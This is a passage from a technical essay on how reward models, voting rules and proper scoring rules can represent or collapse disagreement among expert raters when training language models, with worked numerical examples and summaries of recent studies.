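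A specific rule also hides the decision behind it. Anyone who reads "recommends about 150 mEq" in a rubric sees a medical requirement and can't tell whether the author consulted one doctor or 20, or whether some of them would have given 300. Critics of the sentencing guidelines made a similar complaint. If rubric authors recorded how many experts accepted each item, developers could at least give disputed items less weight. Under GRPO, though, even an item with a small weight determines which answers are reinforced when they differ in nothing else, so developers would have to remove the most disputed items or accept several answers.

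A specification can include worked examples to fill gaps in its rules, much as courts use precedents. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. All five models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues argue that, by the same logic, the models should have written it. The analogy is doubtful because a tobacco company's business plan can be entirely truthful, while the essay would have to argue for a false claim about health. Two people who accept the tobacco example can still disagree about the vaccine essay because they disagree about which features of the example matter.

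Examples may still capture things that experts can't put into a rule, but Ye and Benton's results suggest that this takes many examples. Putting five of the expert's assessments into the grader's instructions achieved little, while fine-tuning on a large number worked well. However, nobody can easily read what the grader has learned, whereas a lawyer or doctor can read a rubric and object to an item.

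Developers can also send disputed cases to a senior reviewer. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a test of whether sources support the claims that cite them. Six models made 1,248 decisions each, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. Many of these disputes arose because the rubric didn't make clear whether a source on the right topic was "relevant" if it contradicted the claim. On the disputed questions of relevance, the models' agreement with the reviewer ranged from 38% to 85%. A reviewer who read "relevant" differently could have produced a different ranking of the models.

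A careful reviewer will usually improve the labels for a factual question, such as whether a page supports a claim. But if the question is normative, a senior panel may just replace the disagreement among many experts with the views of a few. Senior experts can also disagree with each other, as the 1974 sentencing experiment showed. A panel has a stronger claim to decide if it has authority over the question, as an appeals court does, and gives reasons that others can challenge.

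Adjudication also erases the difference between a near-consensus and an even split. Of the 378 disputed decisions, 44% had a single dissenting model and 12% were evenly divided, but each received one final label. Developers could keep the original votes beside that label with almost no extra effort and use them to train a reward model that predicts a spread of ratings.

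## Reward models that represent a spread of judgments

Developers who keep every expert's vote can train a reward model on all the votes instead of one final label. Most reward models would still reduce the votes to a single score per response, and how they do this can change which response scores highest.

### How a standard reward model combines votes

Developers usually train a reward model on people's comparisons of two responses to the same question. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores u(A) and u(B) of two responses into the probability that a rater prefers A:

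P(A preferred to B) = exp(u(A)) ÷ (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

Equal scores give a predicted probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Each response has one score for everybody, so the formula treats disagreement as random variation around a shared view. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when that assumption is false. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions she received. They proved that if every pair of responses appears equally often, the trained model ranks responses by their average win rate against the alternatives, a rule known in voting theory as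 the Borda count.

Suppose that 60% of experts rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Experts prefer A to each rival by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest score. The fitted formula would predict that about 58% of experts prefer B to A, when only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on voting and machine learning, lists this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

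There is a case for B, since every expert ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. But the developer never decided to favour compromises, and the result depends on which responses happen to be in the data. If A and B were equally common and C made up less than a fifth of the responses, A would come first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't remove this dependence.

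Experts could also exploit the rule. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which could matter if the experts work for agencies with a stake in the result.

Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a company with mostly high-income customers trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Suppose information about Pell Grants (American aid for low-income students) is a slight nuisance worth −1 to 80% of customers and is worth +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons. The standard method recovers it when the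 hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. That condition fits careless mistakes better than differences in values, which may affect one response far more than another.

### Means, categories and ensembles

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of ratings for each response instead of one number. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that ordinary reward models gave similar rewards whether raters had agreed about a pair of responses or split over it, while distributional models could identify the divisive responses.

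The simplest version predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and assumes that ratings follow a bell curve. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) ÷ √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. If the means are 7 and 6 and both standard deviations are 1, 76% of raters should prefer A. If both standard deviations are 3, only 59% should.

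A bell curve poorly describes the ratings of a panel split into two camps. Suppose six experts give a response 9 out of 10 and four give it 2. The mean is 6.2 and the standard deviation is 3.4. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation puts 44% of the probability between 4 and 8, although no expert gave a rating in that range.

Another version predicts a separate probability for each rating, so it can put 60% on 9 and 40% on 2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains such a model on comparisons and labels some responses "good", "normal" or "bad" to give the ratings an absolute meaning. The paper also shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which every response has a single-peaked spread of the same shape. In *Diverging Preferences*, a model with separate probabilities for five ratings identified divisive responses better than models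 with only a mean and a variance.

Both versions treat the ratings of two responses as unrelated, even though the same experts judge both. Suppose the six experts rate one response 9 and another 8, while the other four rate them 2 and 1. All ten prefer the first response, but independent draws from the two spreads would rank it higher only 76% of the time.

An ensemble avoids this error by using several reward functions, each of which scores responses as one kind of rater would. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims for ensembles in which the share of functions that score one response above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. It proves that a small ensemble can come close, because the number of functions needed depends on the error the developer will accept, not on the number of raters. But finding an exact match is computationally hard.

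### Estimating the spread with two thresholds

A further problem with models that have a mean and a variance is that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged. Means of 7 and 6 with standard deviations of 1 predict a 76% preference, and so do means of 70 and 60 with standard deviations of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) aims to solve this problem.

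That alone would only change the units. But if a dataset has just one pair of responses per question, the model must infer two means and two standard deviations from a single vote share. A 60–40 vote could come from two almost equal responses that nobody feels strongly about, or from a response that some experts admire and others consider dangerous.

Fang and colleagues add "anchor labels", which record whether a response is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of raters who put the response above each threshold. Then

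standard deviation = (high threshold − low threshold) ÷ (z₁ − z₂)

mean = low threshold + standard deviation × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7, and 84% of raters put a response above 4 and 50% above 7. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, which gives a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 3. If 98% had put it above 4, z₁ would be about 2, and the mean would still be 7, but the standard deviation would be about 1.5.

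The method depends on the experts' judgments following a bell curve. Six of our ten experts put the divisive response above both thresholds and four put it below both, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. Two thresholds can therefore measure a moderate spread, but not the spread of a panel split into two distant groups.

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, models with a mean and a variance but no anchors did about as well as Bradley–Terry models, and models with anchors did better. After training on one dataset of split votes, a three-billion-parameter model with anchors picked the better response in 78% to 82% of pairs on a standard test, compared with 73% without anchors.

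However, the anchor labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the gain may come partly from those judges' opinions, which the other models never received. A single score per response also doesn't show how people disagree about it, so the estimated variance may not describe human disagreement. Using anchor labels from a panel of experts would be a better test.

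### Comparing predicted spreads with people's ratings

A simpler method keeps the single score but changes how far apart training pushes the scores. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a language model judge each training comparison ten times and calculated a margin:

margin = |votes for A − 5| ÷ 5

For ten judgments, the margin is 1 if the vote is unanimous, 0.6 if it is eight to two and 0 if it is evenly split. Training subtracts the margin from the amount by which the preferred response outscores the other before calculating the loss, so it pushes the two scores further apart when more of the judgments agree.

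To test the method, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 other comparisons. For questions with several good answers, the correlation between these estimates and the model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It hardly changed for questions with one correct answer. The gain is modest, the sample is small, and the three people were guessing how others would vote. Ten judgments from one language model may also share blind spots. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether language models can imitate the variety of human preferences is mixed.

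*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted spreads with real repeated ratings. Its model starts from a random number and removes the randomness in small steps, guided by the question and the response, until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times produces 32 scores, which can form one cluster or several.

The researchers used responses that several people had rated from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 24% of the responses had received both low and high ratings. One measure of a prediction's error is how far, on average, its ratings would have to move to match the human ones:

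| Prediction | Error for helpfulness | Error for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model's spread | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| The same overall spread for every response | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| A single score | 1.03 | 1.00 |

The diffusion model did best on this measure, but on two other measures of distance, using the same overall spread for every response was slightly better for correctness. An error of 0.8 points is also large on a scale from 0 to 4.

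The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 38% of those whose ratings were at most one point apart. The model has therefore learned something about where people disagree, but it is not accurate enough to replace a vote.

A reward model that represents a spread of judgments could help a developer decide which cases to send to a panel of experts. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of helpfulness comparisons for which their model's uncertainty was highest, its accuracy rose from 81% on all comparisons to 88% on the rest.

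### One divided panel, several possible rewards

Even a perfect prediction of the spread doesn't settle what the reward should be. Suppose the same ten experts also rate a moderate response, and all of them give it 6. The table compares it with the divisive response, which six experts rate 9 and four rate 2:

| Rule | Divisive response | Moderate response | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.2 | 6 | Divisive |
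| 20th percentile | 2 | 6 | Moderate |
| Worst-off group (the six or the four) | 2 | 6 | Moderate |
| Vote | 6 votes | 4 votes | Divisive |
| Jury with seats in proportion, average rating | 6.2 | 6 | Divisive |
| Jury with equal seats for both groups, average rating | 5.5 | 6 | Moderate |

Small changes in scores can also change which response wins. If the four dissenters gave the divisive response 1 instead of 2, its average would fall to 5.8 and the moderate response would win on average score as well, though the vote would stay the same.

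Shirali and colleagues defend the average because comparisons show how much better a group finds one response than another, but not the absolute level of its ratings. Adding 5 points to all of the four dissenters' ratings would leave their comparisons unchanged. The divisive response would still have the higher average, 8.2 to 8.0. But the worst-off rule would switch from the moderate response to the divisive one, which would now score 7 to the moderate one's 6. The researchers prove that only an average, possibly with unequal weights, always keeps the same order after such shifts, and they argue that unequal weights need a strong justification.

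The argument is much weaker if the experts share a rating scale with a description for each level, because adding 5 points would then change what the ratings mean. Averaging also requires a point to mean the same thing to every expert. Otherwise, someone who uses the whole scale has more influence than someone who never goes below 4 or above 7.

Where safety matters, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose scoring each response by a low quantile of its predicted scores. They trained reward models on comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, then tested the models on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases. A distributional model that used the 1st percentile of its predicted scores did so in 13%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness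 was only two percentage points lower.

Refusing a harmful request is usually a safe option, but many expert decisions have no safe option. If six asylum officers rate "grant" 9 and "refuse" 2, and four give the reverse ratings, both answers have a 20th percentile of 2, so the low quantile can't be used to choose between them. At the very lowest percentiles, a single careless expert could also block a response that everyone else supports.

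*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies an egalitarian principle from social choice theory, that society should maximise the welfare of whoever has least. The model should therefore maximise the average reward of the least satisfied group. This would protect the students who need to hear about Pell Grants if the developer knows which customers they are. The result depends on how the developer draws the groups. If each of two groups contained three experts who rated the divisive response 9 and two who rated it 2, both groups would average 6.2 and that response would win.

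The egalitarian argument is also less convincing for experts than for users. A student who never hears about a grant is worse off, but an asylum officer who is outvoted is not worse off in the same sense. When the officers split six to four, the rule would even recommend tossing a coin, because granting half of these claims at random gives both groups an average of 5.5, whereas always granting them leaves the four dissenters with 2.

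### Votes and selected juries

In the method from *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), each juror is a reward model that imitates one person. The jurors rank several responses, and a published voting rule picks the winner. Freedman favours a vote because people can inspect it and argue about it, unlike the count hidden inside a standard reward model.

A developer still has to choose the voting rule. In the example with responses A, B and C, A wins if each expert votes only for a favourite, and also if the winner is the response that wins the most head-to-head contests. Only the Borda count selects B, because both groups rank C directly below B, as if C were a slightly worse copy. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Language models often produce several nearly identical responses, so Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, whose result doesn't change when a copy is added. This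 rule repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices.

To see how much the choice of voting rule matters, Freedman simulated jurors with values typical of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and had them vote on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Four voting rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of the three questions when the jury mixed all three centuries. The choice of rule probably matters most when the jury is divided, but the experiment was very small and Freedman invented the jurors' values.

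A vote treats a slight preference and a strong objection alike, and it leaves open who should vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes this an explicit choice by having the user assign jury seats to raters with particular characteristics. The system then draws many juries that fit the description and predicts each juror's rating. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

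For our ten experts, the result depends on how jury seats are allocated. The divisive response gets 6.2 and wins if the jury reflects the panel, but gets 5.5 and loses if both groups have equal seats. A developer rating banks could likewise favour strict ratings by giving more seats to federal examiners, or lenient ratings by giving more to state examiners. The method makes the choice of allocation visible, but doesn't show that it is justified.

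### Reasons to use a single number

A model usually has to give one answer. A judge can't impose two prison sentences for the same crime, and someone asking for medical advice may need a clear recommendation. Shirali and colleagues add that a developer often can't tell which type of user is asking. A single policy may also be better where truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. These are good reasons to reduce the spread to one number at the end, but not to discard the votes before then.

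Cost is a stronger reason to do so. Estimating a spread requires several experts per case, and imitating individuals requires many labels from each expert. Shirali and colleagues also studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They found that even when every type of rater labels every comparison, a direct method can reliably find the policy that is best on average only if it ignores every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative is a separate reward model for each type, which costs more to train and store.

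These models can need fairly little data from each person if each model is a different mixture of a few shared scoring functions. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate one person's mixture. With 20 comparisons per juror, the simulated jurors' models ranked pairs of responses correctly 86% to 91% of the time. Real experts may be harder to imitate, as researchers found when they edited a small model to copy how nine experts scored business proposals.

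Some dissent is also error. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same exchange more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. A distributional reward model trained on such ratings could represent passing moods as lasting differences in values.

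Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, since someone who rated every request 100 would be perfectly consistent. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent raters may remove lenient opinions along with mistakes. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

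A safer check is to have each expert rate some cases more than once, and to average the panel's ratings only if each expert's own ratings of a case vary about as much as the ratings do across the panel.

### Acceptable answers that a single winner hides

Reducing raters' judgments to a single winning answer can also discard other answers that most raters consider acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Malaysia, where even the year of independence has two defensible answers. Malaya became independent in 1957, but the country called Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined.

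Twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each question with three responses written by language models, and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 questions (79%), at least two responses each had majority approval. Rewarding only the most accepted response would treat the others as failures. For 44 questions, responses tied for most accepted, so choosing one would have been arbitrary.

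The 79% figure doesn't show that majorities formed around particular answers. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Chua and colleagues also report that the three responses sometimes converged on similar cautious positions, in which case discarding one would lose little.

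The study gives better evidence for a simpler point, that people often accept more than one response. They did so in 70% of their judgments, and their written reasons show that some had thought about why. In a case about workplace solidarity with Gaza, for example, all three participants accepted practical career advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Forcing them to choose one response would have hidden that these two accepted both.

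That loss would matter in expert work. Two doctors might prefer different starting doses while considering both safe, and comparisons alone would make this look like a real dispute. If a developer asked experts to mark every acceptable answer before choosing the best one, the reward model could learn to score a sound second choice much higher than an answer no expert would accept.

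## Reasoning models and rewards for predicting the split

A reward model can represent how experts split, but the language model trained with it may still give a single answer. Developers could instead train the language model to predict the split, with answers such as "about 60% of officers would grant this claim". Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, seem well suited to this because they have room to consider how different people would see a case. But many learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on questions with one right answer.

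### DeepSeek-R1 on texts that divide people

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested five DeepSeek-R1 models, ranging from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Each was compared with an ordinary model built on the same base but trained on human feedback. The models read a text and the instructions given to its human labellers, then predicted what share of the labellers would apply a certain label. One of the five datasets concerned hate speech, one the helpfulness of chatbot replies, and three the emotions in online posts. The labellers were not legal experts judging cases, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges or asylum officers.

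When a share p of people apply the label and the model predicts q, two measures can assess the forecast. The variance correlation compares p(1 − p) with q(1 − q) across many texts. Both quantities are largest for an even split, so the correlation is high if the model predicts disagreement on the texts where people disagree. The second measure is the average distance between p and q. Both measures are necessary, because a forecast of 80% when the true share is 20% has the right amount of disagreement but is off by 60 percentage points.

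Ni and colleagues used 1,000 random texts from each dataset and another 200 divisive ones, on which the minority had between a third and half of the labels. At least two people had dissented on each divisive text, so one careless label couldn't explain the split. Five model sizes, five datasets, and prompts with and without worked examples gave 50 controlled comparisons.

On the divisive texts, the R1 models came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. On random texts, where people mostly agreed, the R1 models had the smaller distance in 62% of comparisons but the higher variance correlation in only 40%.

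When Ni and colleagues asked the ordinary models to reason step by step before predicting, the distance fell in 70% of comparisons on divisive texts and 72% on random ones, so reasoning itself was not the problem. They also made the R1 models think for longer by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with "Wait", but this rarely produced a statistically significant improvement. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports similarly disappointing results from another method borrowed from mathematics, in which a model makes several attempts and a selection step keeps the best.

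The 18% figure measures how often wins occurred, not how large they were. Without worked examples, predictions on divisive texts were off by an average of about 21 percentage points for ordinary models that reasoned step by step, 25 for R1 models, and 26 for ordinary models that answered directly. All three averages are worse than always answering 50%, which would never be more than 17 points off on these texts, though it would do badly on the random ones.

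Two much smaller models did better after training on the human vote shares of up to 2,000 texts per dataset. In eight of the ten test sets, at least one of them had a smaller distance than the best of the large models. But one of these results probably overstates the small model's ability. On divisive chatbot comparisons, it was only 9 points off on average, yet its variance correlation on random comparisons was almost zero (0.003). Its predictions didn't track which comparisons divided people, and it may have predicted close to 50% for all of them.

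To find out why R1 did worse, Ni and colleagues read its reasoning on texts where its forecasts differed most from those of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart. R1's reasoning was usually based on the assumption that everybody would apply the guidelines in the same way, while V3's took account of people's different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code encourages this assumption. That is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate RLVR as the cause, because the four smaller R1 models had learned by imitating the largest one's reasoning and the paired models also differed in other parts of their training.

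### What newer models add

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models, several of them newer than R1, on language questions that 100 people had each answered, such as whether one sentence follows from another. In 19 of 21 comparisons, the model's probabilities were closer to the human distribution after reasoning than before. This doesn't contradict the results for R1, because the paper compared each model with itself, not with a counterpart trained differently.

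Each model then received reasoning that the others had written. The reasoning text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy, but 68% to 83% of the variation in distance from the human distribution depended on which model received the text. Reasoning seems to determine almost completely which answer a model ranks first, and to have much less influence on how much probability the other answers get.

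Other studies suggest that reasoning can narrow the range of answers. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), prompts that asked for explicit reasoning made models worse at reproducing the spread of people's survey answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five leading models, including GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made the models agree more with each other on contested moral cases, such as torturing someone to find a bomb. The study compared the models only with each other, so it is unclear whether reasoning moved them towards the view of most people. A developer who took the models' agreement as a sign that a case was easy could be misled.

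Recent models tend to have trouble with the same cases as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 models' agreement with a human labeller fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the test closest to law, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models about court opinions that three people had labelled. The more the three disagreed, the more often the models chose "uncertain". This might help a developer find contested cases, but an answer of "uncertain" doesn't show whether the experts split 60–40 or 90–10.

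### Confidence in an answer and the vote share

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Whether this is the skill needed to forecast a split depends on what counts as correct.

Ni and colleagues give an example in which 60% of people choose one label and 40% choose the other. If the answer key contains the majority label, a model that chooses it with 100% confidence has no calibration error. As a forecast of the share of people who will choose that label, however, 100% is 40 points too high. If the key instead contained the label of one randomly chosen person, the model would be right only 60% of the time and so would be badly overconfident.

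A calibrated "60%" is therefore the chance that most experts would grant the claim if the model was trained on majority labels, or the chance that a single expert would if it was trained on individual labels. Ni and colleagues call calibration and the prediction of disagreement orthogonal abilities, which is true for majority labels but too strong for individual ones. A developer who wants a model to learn the split should use the experts' individual decisions as labels.

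The reward has to favour forecasts that are accurate for each claim, not just calibrated overall. In a court that grants half of all claims, a model that forecasts a 50% chance of success for every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for telling which claims are more likely to succeed.

### Where each reward is highest

Suppose a share p of officers would grant a claim, and the model states a probability q that an officer would. The developer draws one officer at random, and y is 1 if that officer grants the claim and 0 otherwise. An obvious reward is the probability that the model gave to the officer's decision, which is q for a grant and 1 − q for a refusal. The average reward is

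pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

If p is above one half, 2p − 1 is positive, so every increase in q raises the reward. The best forecast is then 100%, whether 51% or 99% of officers would grant. A reward that checks only whether an answer matches a sampled expert's favours the majority in the same way.

The Brier reward is −(q − y)², the squared error with a minus sign. The average squared error is

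p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) comes from the officers' disagreement, and the model can't change it. The other term is zero only when q equals p, so the best forecast is the true share. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. With p at 0.6, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Stated probability of a grant | Average probability given to the officer's decision | Average squared error |
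|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.52 | **0.24** |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 100% | **0.60** | 0.40 |

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes how the Brier score measures forecasts of future events, where always saying 50% scores 0.25. For a claim that splits officers 60–40, even a forecast that matches the split exactly scores only 0.01 better on average.

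A developer can also lose the benefit of the Brier reward by combining it with standard GRPO. Suppose 60% of officers would grant, the model makes two attempts, stating 70% and 80%, and one officer's decision scores both. If the officer grants, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.04. If she refuses, they are 0.49 and 0.64. The 70% forecast has the lower average error (0.25 against 0.28). But GRPO's rescaling gives the better-scoring attempt an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between them. The 80% forecast therefore gets +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in 40%, so training pushes the model upwards, away from the true share.

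This is the same distortion that moved prison sentences from the mean towards the median. For a yes-or-no label, the median is the majority answer. The developer could leave out the division by the standard deviation. If several officers have decided the claim, it would be simpler to score forecasts against their vote share, because the closer forecast would then always score higher.

### Rewards for an answer and a confidence

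Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and its confidence q that the answer was correct. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the best confidence is q = p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance. If one officer's decision is the key and 60% would grant, "grant, 60%" earns 0.36 on average and "refuse, 40%" earns 0.16.

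The correctness term is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Even with the correctness term, some penalties can still favor such an answer. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has no limit on its penalty. If it replaced the Brier penalty, "grant, 60%" would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the zero for an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that suitably bounded scoring rules avoid this problem.

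A seven-billion-parameter model was trained on factual questions after some of the paragraphs needed to answer them were removed. RLCR achieved 62.1% accuracy, close to the 63.0% of ordinary RLVR, but reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 points to 3. In a separate mathematics experiment, the gap fell from 26 points to 10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. On six unfamiliar kinds of question, the RLCR model trained on factual questions still had a gap of 21 points, compared with 46 for RLVR. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its gap on the factual questions only from 37 points to 34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

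These targets were facts and mathematical answers, not human judgments. The model learned to recognise uncertainty caused by missing evidence, which resembles the doubt about whether an asylum seeker was threatened a second time. This doesn't show that it could learn how officers divide over the word "reasonably". On unfamiliar questions, it also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. That would be a serious flaw in a forecast of vote shares, which have to add up to 100%.

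### Rewards based on human answers

A model can also learn a split without stating a number. *SanSi* (2026) rewards each sampled answer with 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, minus the probability the model had given to that answer. Suppose 60% of officers would grant a claim and the model grants it 80% of the time. A grant then earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, and a refusal earns 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, so the model starts to refuse more often. Once it grants 60% of the time, both answers earn zero on average and its grant rate stops shifting. This training in effect optimizes the Brier score. In all three of *SanSi*'s runs, it gave better calibration than supervised training, with about the same accuracy.

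*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a closely related reward for human opinions. Its four-billion-parameter model simulated American survey respondents, each described by up to 12 characteristics such as age, party and religion. For questions without ordered answers, the reward for an answer was the share of people in the respondent's group who gave it, minus the share of the model's recent answers for that group that were the same, plus a point if it matched the individual's actual answer.

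Compared with a model rewarded only for matching individuals, the new model's answers were 34.5% closer to the human distributions on familiar questions and 14.6% closer on new ones. Accuracy was about the same, at 52% to 54% for both models. The new model's answers were still far from the human distributions, perhaps partly because its two rewards compete. Suppose 60% of a group say yes and the model can't tell its members apart. With equal weights, and ignoring GRPO's rescaling, the rewards balance only when the model says yes 70% of the time, rather than 60%.

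A supervised method in the same experiment matched the distributions much more closely, but it mostly missed the differences between groups, capturing them less well than the untrained model had. Ma and colleagues show that a method that ignores who is answering can reproduce the overall split on each question almost perfectly. For bank ratings, a model could learn that 40% of examiners would downgrade a bank without learning that most of those who would work for federal agencies.

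Developers can also correct a language model's ratings without retraining the model. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) adjusts a judge model so that its predictions fit people's ratings, and tests those predictions against individual ratings with proper scoring rules. The method did better than every other correction tested on 12 of 14 tests. Its average error was 0.47, compared with 0.99 for the unadjusted judge.

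### Learning splits without reinforcement

Supervised training on individual labels already uses a proper scoring rule. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer, and its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true share of experts who give each answer. Reinforcement learning is useful mainly when the developer wants the model to reason before it forecasts and has no example reasoning for it to imitate.

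In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers. They used some for supervised training and kept the rest for testing. Much of the data was human opinions, preferences and ratings, and some came from random processes such as draws from a bell curve. Each training example paired a task description with a series of answers, often all from one person, so that the model learned to adjust its forecasts as it saw more answers.

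The researchers tested three models on seven unfamiliar datasets, most of them about human responses. Compared with the pretrained versions, which had learned only to continue text, the versions trained with Spectrum Tuning matched the true distributions better in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The ordinary chat versions did worse than the pretrained ones on every dataset. The usual chatbot training therefore seems to damage an ability the model already had, while Spectrum Tuning mostly preserves and sometimes improves it.

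*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes a system that won both parts of a competition to predict how labellers disagree about irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The system used Spectrum Tuning, predicted each labeller's answers separately, and then combined them. But Spectrum Tuning helped significantly on only one of the four datasets. Examples of each person's earlier labels mattered more. With only one example per person, the average error on paraphrases rose from 0.119 to 0.216. A developer who wants to predict how particular judges would vote may gain more from examples of their past decisions than from a new training method.

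### What one label per case can teach

The Brier reward leads the model to the true share only if training includes many officers' decisions on the same claim, or on claims the model can't tell apart. Across 100 similar files with 60 grants and 40 refusals, the best single forecast for all of them is 60%. But if a file appears with one recorded grant, a forecast of 100% gives the lowest squared error for that file. A model that memorises the verdicts in its training data therefore gets a perfect score, just as it would with a simpler reward, so the developer needs to measure forecasts on files not used for training.

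Rewarding predictions of the split also requires many labels. For a 60–40 split, forecasting 60% instead of 50% lowers the squared error by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single label has a standard deviation of about 0.1. It would take roughly 400 independent decisions to distinguish that gain from chance at two standard errors. Four hundred decisions by five judges would be much less informative, because each judge's decisions reflect the same habits.

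A more basic problem is that one label per file isn't enough to distinguish disagreement among the experts from the model's ignorance. Suppose the officers in one office all agree on which 60 of 100 files to grant and which 40 to refuse, based on a detail the model misses. In another office, the officers split 60–40 on every file. Both offices produce about 60 grants and 40 refusals, and the model's best forecast for every file is a 60% chance of a grant, even though the officers in the first office never disagree.

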